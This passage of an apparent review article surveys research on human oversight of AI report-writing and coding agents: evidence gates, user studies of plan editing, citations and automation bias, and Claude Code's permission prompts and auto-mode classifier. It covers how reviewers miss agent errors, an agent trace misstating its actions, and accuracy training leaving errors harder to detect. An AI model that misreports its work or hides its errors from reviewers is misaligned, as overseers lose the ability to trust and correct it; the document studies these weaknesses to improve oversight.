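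Traceability may also make the writing worse. On the benchmark closest to report writing, VeriGraph scored 3.31 for content, compared with 4.80 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet without tools. Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to format, since VeriGraph assembles its answer from the graph and LLM judges tend to prefer flowing prose. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet still scored 4.55 with code tools, so format may not fully explain the gap.

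### Deciding what counts as evidence before writing

In *REPORT-OPS*, Konate, Akewar and colleagues (2026) compared checking an answer afterwards with planning its evidence beforehand. They tested their agent, which reports on the operation of a US supercomputing center, on 68 questions with three models. A report passed if its average score from two LLM judges was at least 80 out of 100.

| Setup | Reports that passed | Claims with valid support |
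|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4.43% | 24.86% |
| Model with document search | 6.43% | 23.55% |
| Document search, then a check of the answer | 7.02% | 25.61% |
| Planned search with structured records | 70.42% | 40.58% |
| Planned search, structured records and an evidence gate | 68.63% | 90.06% |

Adding a check of the finished answer to document search improved results by less than one percentage point, and the two together were only 2.6 points better than the model alone. A late check can reject a bad claim but can't supply a record the search missed.

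The large gain came from specifying beforehand what evidence an answer needs. Suppose a manager asks why use of the center's Perlmutter supercomputer fell in a particular month. Under the researchers' rules, the agent must look for the official usage figure, the queue of waiting jobs, and records of outages and maintenance. A record counts only if it covers the right system and period, uses the right definition, and comes from a suitable source. A long queue is evidence against falling demand. An outage on another machine is irrelevant, and a staff member's comment can't replace the official figure.

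The evidence gate then marks each required item as present, missing, invalid, conflicting or unavailable. The system answers, qualifies its answer or withholds the claim, depending on the result. It treats "unavailable" differently from "missing" because a database that times out provides no evidence about whether an outage happened.

Without the gate, 70% of reports passed although only 41% of claims had valid support, so a pass was weak evidence that a report's claims were supported. The gate more than doubled the share of supported claims, with no significant change in the pass rate.

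The gate did little to stop the agents from answering too confidently. Nine questions called for a qualified answer and four called for no answer. The agents gave an unqualified answer to these questions 77% of the time with the gate and 82% without it. On questions that asked why something had happened, even the best setup gave a supported explanation only 56% of the time.

The comparison favors the planned search in two ways. The model alone had no access to the center's records, so it was bound to do badly. The researchers also wrote the rules, the questions and the reference answers from the same facility's records, and another organization would need its own rules. Still, the result supports having someone who knows the field write down what counts as evidence, much as the instructor's brief helped Yao and colleagues' course generator.

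### Repairing the step that caused an error

Records can also help people fix the process behind a bad result. *A Composable Agentic System for Automated Visual Data Reporting* (Gyarmati, Moritz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a dataset into a report with interactive charts. The system stores a trace of the agents' actions and the data behind each chart. Each finding also comes with a notebook of code that an analyst can run to reproduce the data query and the chart.

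One early report on research papers split a scatterplot by whether each paper had a replicability stamp. The two groups were very uneven in size, so the comparison was weak. An analyst who follows the trace can see that the planning agent chose this field because of a misleading hint from a tool that summarizes the data. The analyst then changes the tool so that it suggests only fields whose values vary enough. The new rule applies to every later report, whereas rewording one prompt might have fixed only one chart.

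This example comes from the developers, who did not test whether traces help other analysts find faults. A permanent rule can also cause new problems. Cancelled buses are rare, so a rule against uneven groups might stop the system from separating them from the rest, even though an official may care about them most.

The notebook doesn't cover the report's text either. A model writes the text from an image of each chart, so the text could describe a chart incorrectly even if the chart is reproducible.

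Konate and colleagues test repairs before adopting them. When a report fails, an LLM uses the trace to locate the faulty rule and proposes a small change, such as requiring queue records for any question about why usage fell. A person accepts or rejects the proposal without editing it. The system then adopts the change only if it meets three conditions:

- It fixes at least 10% of the failures it targets.
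- It doesn't lower the pass rate on related questions.
- It breaks no more than 10% of the cases that used to pass.

Over five rounds with three models, the system adopted a change on 10 of 15 occasions. Repairs fixed 91% of the targeted failures with or without these tests. Without the tests, 6% of the cases that used to pass ended up failing, compared with none when the tests were in place. However, 3% failed even when nobody changed the rules, which makes this difference less impressive.

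### Training models to make visible errors

DAPO-V, a training method from November 2026, tries to reduce the errors that people find hardest to detect, without adding records to the output. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) were concerned that training a model only for accuracy might leave it with errors that are harder to notice.

Researchers studied models that describe images and answer questions about them, because a person can check such claims by looking. Their dataset has 2,728 items, 1,114 with obvious errors, 715 with elusive ones and 899 with none. To sort the errors, 65 volunteers judged whether claims matched images, with five people per claim and a limit of 20 seconds. Everyone rejected a claim about a toy gun that wasn't in the picture, but only 20% rejected the claim that a boat was wooden.

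The training uses these results to decide how much to penalize a wrong answer. If *a* is the share of people who judged the claim correctly, the reward is

1 for a right answer, and −*k*(1 − *a*) for a wrong one

With *k* = 1, a wrong answer about the boat gets a penalty of 0.8, while a wrong answer about the toy gun gets no penalty but earns no reward. The method raises *k* when the weighted error rate is above a set limit and lowers it when the rate is below.

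DAPO-V improved accuracy on the elusive items by 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points across three models, and overall accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 points, compared with training for accuracy alone. Pang and colleagues then showed ten people 100 false sentences from each version of one model, without telling them which version had written each one.

| Version | Accuracy on the dataset | False sentences detected | Average time per sentence |
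|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.71% | 70.0% | 12.39 seconds |
| Trained for accuracy alone | 77.34% | 60.0% | 13.15 seconds |
| Trained with DAPO-V | 79.04% | 77.2% | 11.84 seconds |

Training for accuracy alone made errors less common but the remaining ones harder to detect. Multiplying the error rate by the share of errors people missed gives a rough estimate of the net effect. Per 100 answers, people would miss about 12 errors from the original model, 9 after accuracy training and 5 after DAPO-V. These figures are only illustrative because the accuracy and detection rates come from different tasks.

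The human study is small and somewhat artificial. The models were instructed to make bold guesses about unclear details, which encouraged errors. Participants also saw about ten false sentences for every true one, whereas most sentences in a real report are probably true. The method may not work for reports, where a wrong figure can look exactly like a correct one until someone opens the source.

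### What is left to a person

The table shows which of the four properties each design checks. It leaves out DAPO-V, which checks none of them and is meant only to make a person's own check more likely to succeed.

| Design | Source exists | Source supports the claim | Computation is reproducible | Claim answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, in four databases | Only for measured numbers | Partly, through stored results | No |
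| Jia and colleagues | Yes, among retrieved sources | Yes, judged by an LLM | No | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Yes, for data files | Partly; a claim can mislabel a value | Yes | Only during training |
| Konate and colleagues | Yes, among the center's records | Yes, by written rules | No | Partly, by withholding answers |
| Gyarmati and colleagues | Yes, for the dataset | No | Yes | No |

People still have to write the evidence rules, read the labels on calculated values, and decide whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. They also have to open the links, which a design can make easy but can't guarantee.

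The last property is the hardest to automate because the only record of what the official wanted may be a one-sentence request. An approved specification would be a better record. If it calls for "excess waiting time, all week", a program can reject a figure that covers only weekday mornings.

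## Experiments with people who plan, steer and check

Approved specifications and source links help only if people write the specifications well and open the links. Scripted interventions can't show whether people do this, because the researchers decide in advance what the simulated person will notice. Experiments with live participants can, if they measure the quality of the result as well as how the participants felt about it.

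### Showing the steps

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) was an early test of whether people do better when they can see and change a model's intermediate results. One task was to make English and French flashcards for a trip to Paris. The other was to turn a paragraph criticizing someone's presentation into friendly feedback, with suggestions for each of three problems. The "chain" interface split the work into steps, and participants could edit the output of each step before the next one used it. For the feedback task, the model listed the problems, suggested improvements for each one, and combined them into a paragraph. The comparison interface offered the same model in a single text box.

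Twenty employees of a large software company each did one of the tasks with both interfaces.

| Measure | Chain | Text box |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control (out of 7) | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Help in thinking through the task (out of 7) | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Result matched the goal (out of 7) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Average time | 14.6 minutes | 12.4 minutes |
| Reran the model without changing anything | 36% | 51% |
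| Edits that refined the model's output | 77% | 41% |

The difference in time was not statistically significant. Two raters who didn't know which interface had produced each result preferred the chain's version in 17 and 16 of the 20 pairs. A rater with no real preference would produce a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 4 only about 1% of the time. In this experiment, the chain improved both the result and the feeling of control.

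Some of the gain may come from a good plan rather than from editing, as in the ViviDoc comparisons, because the researchers had designed the steps. Four of the ten people who made flashcards in the text box used the model only as a translator, while the chain also had it suggest situations that a traveler might face. The model, LaMDA, was about as capable as GPT-3, and a current model could do all the steps in one response.

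The way people made corrections probably depends less on the model. In the chain, they could keep a good list of problems and change one weak suggestion. One participant who tried to reproduce the steps in the text box was "very nervous to edit anything" because the effect on the final text was unclear. But nine participants found the chain more complex, and four had trouble seeing how a change would affect the final result.

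### Damage to a good plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared an agent working with human involvement to one working alone. The study assigned 248 online participants to four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. The agent, which used GPT-3.5, carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of its initial plans were flawed and three were correct.

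The table shows how often each group ended with the right result.

| Task | Initial plan | Agent alone | Edited plan | Supervised actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
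| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Involvement made no significant difference on average, but it had clear effects on some tasks. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so the agent always skipped a transaction. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but only about one in ten got the right result.

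Editing did more harm in the alarm task, where the plan was already correct. Success fell from 95% to 75% when participants could edit the plan but not supervise the actions. Plan quality ratings also fell for all three correct plans, from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. One complained that the plan was "far, far too detailed", so some people may have deleted details that the agent needed.

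Whether editing helps therefore depends on how good the plans are to begin with. Let *p* be the share of plans that would work unedited, *c* the chance that a person fixes a bad plan, and *d* the chance that a person breaks a good one. Editing helps if

(1 − *p*)*c* > *pd*

*c* was about 10% in the currency task, and *d* was about 21% in the alarm task, where success fell by 20 points from 95%. At those rates, editing would help only if fewer than about a third of the plans were good. This threshold is only an illustration, since each rate comes from one task. But if an agent's plans work 95% of the time, people must be more than 19 times as likely to fix a bad plan as to break a good one for editing to help. This becomes harder as agents improve, unless the people editing the plans know something the agent doesn't.

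For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan could not prevent this. Supervising the agent's actions raised success from 6% to 23%, although most supervisors still let the wrong itinerary through.

Participants had trouble telling good plans from bad ones. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, they trusted about 87% of both the correct and the flawed ones. Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, since the credit card plan usually worked anyway. But the unedited currency plan never worked, and 80% to 89% of the participants in those groups still trusted it.

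Involvement also made the work more demanding and left people less confident. Lower confidence could be useful with an agent that fails almost half the time, but He and colleagues found that involvement didn't make participants better at judging when to trust it.

### Changing the plan during the work

Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* could not return to the plan once the agent had started. One said they would rather "plan, test, observe" and then revise the plan. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built *Cocoa*, a research assistant that works this way. It puts an editable plan inside the user's document, and the user can assign each step to the agent or do it themselves. The user can also correct a step's results, run the step again, and change the rest of the plan in response.

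Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers used Cocoa on one open question from their own projects and an ordinary chat on another. Both systems used the same agent, based on GPT-4o.

| Median rating (out of 5) | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer | 4 | 3 |
| Easy to use | 4 | 4.5 |
| General usefulness | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Only the difference in steering was significant, and no participant rated Cocoa below the chat for steering. These ratings have a baseline, unlike those from ViviDoc's users. But the chat didn't show an editable plan, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing a plan from the benefit of changing it.

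People felt more in control of Cocoa than of the chat but didn't find its output more useful. No independent rater judged the results, so they may have improved in ways the participants didn't notice. With Cocoa, participants spent 34% of the session reading output without changing it and 15% correcting results, compared with 54% and 3% in the chat. One participant reran a search for papers to cover preferred journals and conferences, then updated the later steps. Similarly, a user of the bus-briefing agent could discover that the city has no official figures and change the measure before the agent writes any text.

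Most participants assigned every step to the agent, even though they could take over steps. Some wanted to see what the agent could do, and others thought the session was too short for them to do steps themselves.

### Source links and checking time

People who check a text have to find a problem before they can correct it. SymGen, the method in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), makes numbers easier to trace. The model writes a reference to a field in a table, such as "home team's points", and software fills in the value. When readers point at a number, they see which field it came from.

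Sixty online participants each checked four summaries of basketball games against tables of statistics. Two of the four had these links. The researchers had made some summaries incorrect by replacing one number with a value from another field that differed from it by no more than two.

With the links, participants took 20% less time on average to decide whether a summary contained an error. They felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier, but they were no better at finding errors. A 20% reduction would cut the time needed to check an 80-claim report from four hours to 3 hours and 12 minutes, which is useful but still longer than most people would spend.

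The experiment also favored careful checking, because participants knew that a summary might contain an error, earned a bonus for correct answers, and had all the evidence in one place. The researchers warn that the words around a correctly linked number can still be wrong. For example, a reader could follow a link to the right waiting time and still not know whether "fairly reliable" describes it accurately.

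### What people see in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. To see how people used the agent's ordinary trace, the researchers asked participants to do tasks such as calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task were wrong. In six runs, the agent guessed a youth price it couldn't find. Only three participants noticed the guess, and none of them got the right answer.

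A trace can also contain false statements. While ordering a pizza and two side dishes, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it. The browser showed that it had added only two.

The researchers then tried shorter ways to present a finished run:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a written explanation with links to screenshots.
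- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, plus the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants judged whether the agent's answer to a question was correct. They could also say they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as the right response for some tasks.

| Presentation | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
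|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it shows that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the page. The specification directs attention to what the answer needs, and one participant valued it for showing what the agent had failed to find.

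The evidence for the specification is suggestive at best. Each presentation came with different questions, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the questions were. The researchers also prepared the summaries by hand, and software might not identify the important assumptions as well.

They next built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared it with the existing one. They reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

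| Outcome | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent after missing an error | 0.85 |

A *g* of −0.65 means that a typical person with the new interface was faster than about three-quarters of people with the old one. The researchers found no meaningful improvement in accuracy, though a study with 12 people could easily miss a moderate one. The increase in confidence is more worrying, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to keep checking.

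### Citations that nobody opens

Readers can also treat a citation as evidence without checking it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read AI-generated search results on topics such as inflation and gun control, and rated how accurate, believable, complete, unbiased and trustworthy the results were. Adding reference links significantly increased trust, and the increase was the same when the links were invented, broken or otherwise invalid.

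The effect was significant for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six topics, which included vaccines and immigration. One benefit of links was that people clicked more and spent longer on results that included them, but the extra attention didn't lead them to trust valid references more than invalid ones.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants received relevant citations, while others received random ones taken from other people's questions. Citations increased trust even when they were random, and five had no more effect than one.

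Unlike Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues found that people trusted random citations less than relevant ones. This may be because a web address from someone else's question is often obviously irrelevant, whereas an invented reference can look plausible. Participants who had checked a random citation rated their trust in the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference was not significant, so random citations seem to have lost their advantage over no citations once participants checked them.

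People checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). This overstates careful checking, because it includes answers where someone only hovered over a citation to see its web address. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but the experiment can't show whether checking reduced their trust or doubt made them check.

A link to real punctuality data would make the report easier to check and more persuasive for the official with the bus briefing. If the official never opens the link, it would make the report more persuasive without helping the official check it.

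### Automation bias and what reduces it

Automation bias can lead people to accept a wrong output despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning. An official might believe a briefing's claim that the buses are "fairly reliable" despite many complaints, or never ask about Sunday services because the briefing doesn't mention them.

When an agent is usually right, most checks find nothing and checking starts to look like wasted effort, so the bias is not simply laziness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires. This is a plausible concern about long-term use, but most of these experiments lasted no more than a couple of hours, which is too short to test it.

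People notice an agent's mistakes more easily when the failure is visible, such as a crashed program, than when it is silent, such as a missing paragraph. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an agent returned a correct solution, one with a plausible defect and no warning, or one whose defect caused a visible failure. Participants often missed the silent defects while remaining confident, but readily identified the faulty work when the failure was visible.

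Experience with AI doesn't seem to help people much in checking an agent's work. In He and colleagues' study, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had produced the right result (a correlation of −0.20), as were people who were generally more inclined to trust technology (−0.17).

General warnings can lead people to reject good information as well as bad. Li and Aral highlighted parts of the search results in colors that showed how confident the AI was. The highlighting reduced trust even when it marked some passages as highly certain. Lower trust helps only when a text is wrong, so a useful warning has to make readers doubt the wrong sentences more than the right ones.

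*RELIC* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tried to make warnings more specific. The system generates several answers to the same request, splits the main answer into claims, and shows which of the other answers support or contradict each one. For example, a reader might see that the answers agree on a person's nationality but not on their profession. Ten participants found the system useful and looked for evidence instead of just reading. But the study had no comparison group, and the method can miss a false claim that the model repeats in every answer.

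He and colleagues review other remedies. Explanations reduced overreliance in some experiments but not others, and tutorials helped correct some biases. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that forcing people to think before accepting an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. A writing agent could do this by asking the official which bus measure suits the briefing before revealing its own choice.

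### When people and AI do worse together

Before today's agents, experiments had already shown that human involvement can make results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

This is a demanding standard. Suppose a person alone gets 70% of answers right, an AI alone gets 90%, and together they get 85%. The pair does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. A hospital that requires a doctor to make the final decision might still welcome the improvement from 70% to 85%, while a company deciding whether to add a reviewer would care about the drop from 90%.

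Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in tasks where people made decisions, but gains in tasks where they created content. Writing a briefing is creating content and approving one is making a decision, so the official contributes more by choosing the measure and describing the readers than by judging whether a finished page is correct.

The newer experiments fit this pattern loosely. People produced better feedback and flashcards when they could shape each step, but they struggled to judge finished plans and answers. *AI Chains* didn't test the model working alone, so it can't show that the person and the model together did better than either alone.

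### Is human review worth having?

These results support a serious objection to human review, which is that a company could record thousands of approvals and learn very little about whether its reports were right. Participants trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones, source links didn't help them find more errors, and a better interface made them more confident in the errors they missed.

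Supervising an agent is also demanding, and it doesn't always help people correct the work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. The paper lists mental effort and "attentional tunneling", a narrowing of attention, among the drawbacks of supervision. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a separate study that compared ways to oversee computer-using agents. The method of oversight affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

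The value of review depends on what the reviewer sees and when, so an average across all forms of review can hide differences between them. If 20 of an agent's 100 answers were wrong, reviewers using the flowchart would miss about 12 of them, and those using the specification would miss about 7. For the trip to Japan, supervising the agent's actions nearly quadrupled the success rate, while editing the plan had no effect.

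This reply is persuasive, but even with the specification, participants misjudged about a third of the wrong answers, and three-quarters of the people who supervised the trip to Japan still ended up with the wrong result. A better design can make review more useful without making it reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

Visible warnings are also hard to provide for written reports, because no program can warn the official that Sunday services are missing unless someone has specified that the briefing should cover them. People therefore probably contribute most by stating such requirements early and then checking the agent's assumptions against them, but none of these experiments tested that combination on a full report.

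## Interviews, usage data and review rules from practice

Some experienced authors set their requirements early and check a model's work afterwards, without a researcher telling them to. Interviews and usage logs can show how people divide the work on their own projects, but not which division gives the best results.

### What expert authors hand over

*Harnessing LLMs Without Surrendering Control* (2026) reports interviews with 12 people who make visual data stories, which use charts and text to explain data to the public. All had published research in the field or done well in a data storytelling contest. Nine used LLMs every day. The interviews lasted 20 to 35 minutes and covered real projects, from the first idea to publication.

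The authors mostly used LLMs to write and debug code, process data, and add routine features like tooltips. They mostly decided the main idea, the order of the story, the interpretation of the data and the choice of charts themselves. One said the team already knew which charts it wanted, but "the code part was all written with the LLM". How they divided the work varied. One author was open to a model drafting the narrative but would not ask it about design. Another asked a model for a list of possible themes, then sketched the design on paper with a human partner.

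Their reasons for doing a task themselves included that it depended on their own point of view, that its claims needed human judgment, and that a model's version might be clichéd. They also knew they would have to answer for the finished story.

Dividing the work by task has a weakness, because carrying out a task also involves intermediate decisions. An author who delegates data processing for a bus briefing may also be delegating the choice to leave out cancelled buses. The study relied on what authors said about their work and did not check their finished stories for such choices.

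The authors in the study kept control partly by restricting the model before it generated anything. One first prepared an outline and design specifications. Another found that raw data alone rarely led to a good result, but a clear perspective in the prompt did. The study recommends that software permanently store such constraints, including the audience, required evidence and any prohibited claims. Stored constraints would come close to a specification if later stages had to follow them.

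Constraints can also narrow the result too much. One author said the model had expanded their thinking but, unlike a person in a discussion, "tends to go along with me". Others worried that polished early drafts would make them settle on an idea too soon. The study suggests asking for rough drafts and counterarguments early on.

Authors who delegated production had more checking to do. One checked whether each source the model gave had a real link and a conclusion that fit. Another missed doing the work, because they now reviewed the model's text instead of revising their own. These specialists may care more about originality than most people do, and the study did not compare the quality of stories made with different divisions of work.

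### Approvals and interruptions

Usage logs record what people do, which may differ from what they tell an interviewer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each of the agent's actions by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. They could also interrupt a turn, the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

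| Behavior | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns interrupted by the user | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions is evidence against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, or because their turns are longer and offer more chances to interrupt.

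The experienced group is also unusual. The data covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and ends in early 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had used the agent several times a day. People who disliked it had probably left long before reaching 750 sessions.

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and another 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It did better than the models in Su and Cardie's tests, which answered nearly every ambiguous question, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself also classified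 the reasons for the interruptions and stops.

In a broader sample of agents built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because actions without human involvement were sometimes classified as having it. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so long jobs may get the least supervision per step.

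Most of this evidence concerns programming. Claude Code users overwhelmingly write software, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions in the broader sample. Anthropic notes that people can test code before releasing it, and that supervision may change more slowly where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Reliable work or tired reviewers

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many users click without reading. The rate alone can't show this, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if the agent's work were reliable. If 1% of prompts deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and someone who approved every prompt without reading it would approve 100%.

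To separate these explanations, researchers need prompts whose right answer they already know. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured. Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and blocked.

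The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught only 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since testers failed to refuse about 83% even at the start. Some may not have recognized the danger. Others may have cared less because the code wasn't theirs, so developers protecting their own projects might do better.

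Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may more often contain something they want to change. A plan shows choices that users can judge against their goal, whereas a permission prompt shows one command from the middle of the work.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans from August 14, 2026. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Software developer Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

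The comparison only partly applies to a writing agent. Auto mode blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and leaving a topic out of a report is none of these.

### Why usage data rarely settles causes

The same post compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag, so the difference may not mean that auto mode prevents harm.

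Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, 10 of them harmful in each, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they also flagged 149 harmless sessions with manual approval and 407 in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions that were harmful would be 10/159 (6.3%) with manual approval and 10/417 (2.4%) in auto mode. The modes would be equally safe and differ only in the number of false alarms. The real difference may well arise because auto mode is safer, as the experiment suggests, but the flagged sessions can't establish that.

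Users of auto mode on business plans also produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Auto mode may have made them more productive, or more productive developers may have adopted it sooner. The count does not measure whether the changes were good.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* states that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If those interruptions include permission prompts, this comparison is almost true by definition, because removing the prompts would lengthen the gaps even if people supervised exactly as before.

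Observation can still show how common a practice is and suggest explanations to test. To find out whether automatic approval changes the quality of the work, a company could randomly assign new users to different defaults and have reviewers assess the results without knowing each user's default.

### A signature on each document

Some organizations set the amount of review themselves instead of leaving it to each user. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes a workflow at a large industrial company where an agent drafts software architecture documents, which record how a system is structured and why. The agent works from approved diagrams, a catalog of official component names and a folder of background material. If it lacks information for a section, it must insert a visible "TODO" marker instead of plausible text.

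Two people must then sign an approval table. The architect responsible for the document checks the diagrams, the reasons for each decision and the component names. A chief architect or system owner checks that the document fits the wider system. A revision history lists each change and the reviewer who requested it. The document lists the agent as its source until a person has reviewed it.

Thirteen architects and engineers spent about 30 minutes generating and reviewing a draft, then gave interviews. Eleven said that using such a document without human review would be unacceptable. Nine found or suspected at least one error, and one draft described the wrong component. The four who found none lacked both knowledge of the feature and time to review the draft.

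Nine participants also accepted the draft largely as it stood. Since the study had 13 participants, at least five must have both accepted the draft and found or suspected an error. They may have corrected the error first. Several blamed the time limit or their unfamiliarity with the feature. One participant estimated that reading, understanding and correcting such a document would take at least a day in normal work.

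Signing a document can give people a sense of responsibility that clicking a button does not. One participant felt no ownership of the draft because "there was no input from my side", while another would feel ownership after reviewing and signing it. But a third warned that a professional-looking document tempts people to skip the review. The signature would then come from someone who had not checked the document.

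Klatt and colleagues also had an LLM score 13 agent drafts against the earlier documents they replaced. The median score for qualities such as completeness and consistency was 67% for the earlier documents and 89% for the drafts. The scoring model belonged to the same family as the models that wrote the drafts, and labels identified the agent's work. The scores measured whether the documents were well structured, not whether the designs were right. Nobody had reviewed the drafts, so the comparison can't show how many errors the two signatures remove.

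### A pipeline steered by engagement

A second arrangement uses much less human time per document. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes a pipeline that published 26 guides to AI tools between March and July 2026. One operator chooses a topic, approves an outline, and later approves the complete guide and its promotional posts. The agent may ask at most one question between the two approvals.

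The pipeline uses videos and online forums to find out what people want to read, but every factual claim has to come from official documentation. After publication, a program scores each promotional post:

engagement = reactions + 3 × comments + 2 × shares

The most successful post had 523 reactions, 1,711 comments and 7 shares, for a score of 5,670. Twice a week, an automated analysis uses the scores to update a strategy file, which contains rules for later guides and a list of ideas not to try again. The operator can override any rule.

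One rule favored openings that challenge a common view, because posts with such openings had scored 1.83 times the average in a first batch of 16. In the next batch of 20, that fell to about 1.29 times, so chance may have inflated the first result. Rules can also be removed from the strategy file, as happened when openings about the creator's own story became the worst performers.

The engagement score can't reveal factual errors. Readers comment a keyword on the post to receive a guide, so most of the score comes from people who have not yet read it. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure factual error rates or whether readers learned anything.

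They do report one failure, in which a backup web search produced a list of topics that looked authoritative but missed a directly relevant one. The pipeline now stops if its list of video channels is missing, if it finds no videos, if fewer than five channels return results, or if a scanner error triggers the backup search. A failed search is easier to detect automatically than a missing topic. A bus-briefing agent could similarly stop when the Sunday data fails to load.

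| | Architecture workflow | Education pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Two named roles sign each document | One operator approves the outline and the finished guide |
| Human time | At least a day to check a document, by one estimate | About 30 minutes per guide for all tasks, by the operator's estimate |
| Input to later documents | Approved documents | Engagement scores and corrections from review |
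| Errors reported | 9 of 13 participants found or suspected one | One failed topic search; no factual error rate |

At three minutes per claim, an operator could check at most ten claims in 30 minutes. The difference in time may be reasonable, because a wrong architecture document could mislead a whole engineering team. But neither study counted the errors that remained after approval, so the faster process might be less accurate or just as accurate.

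### The EU's rule on public-interest text

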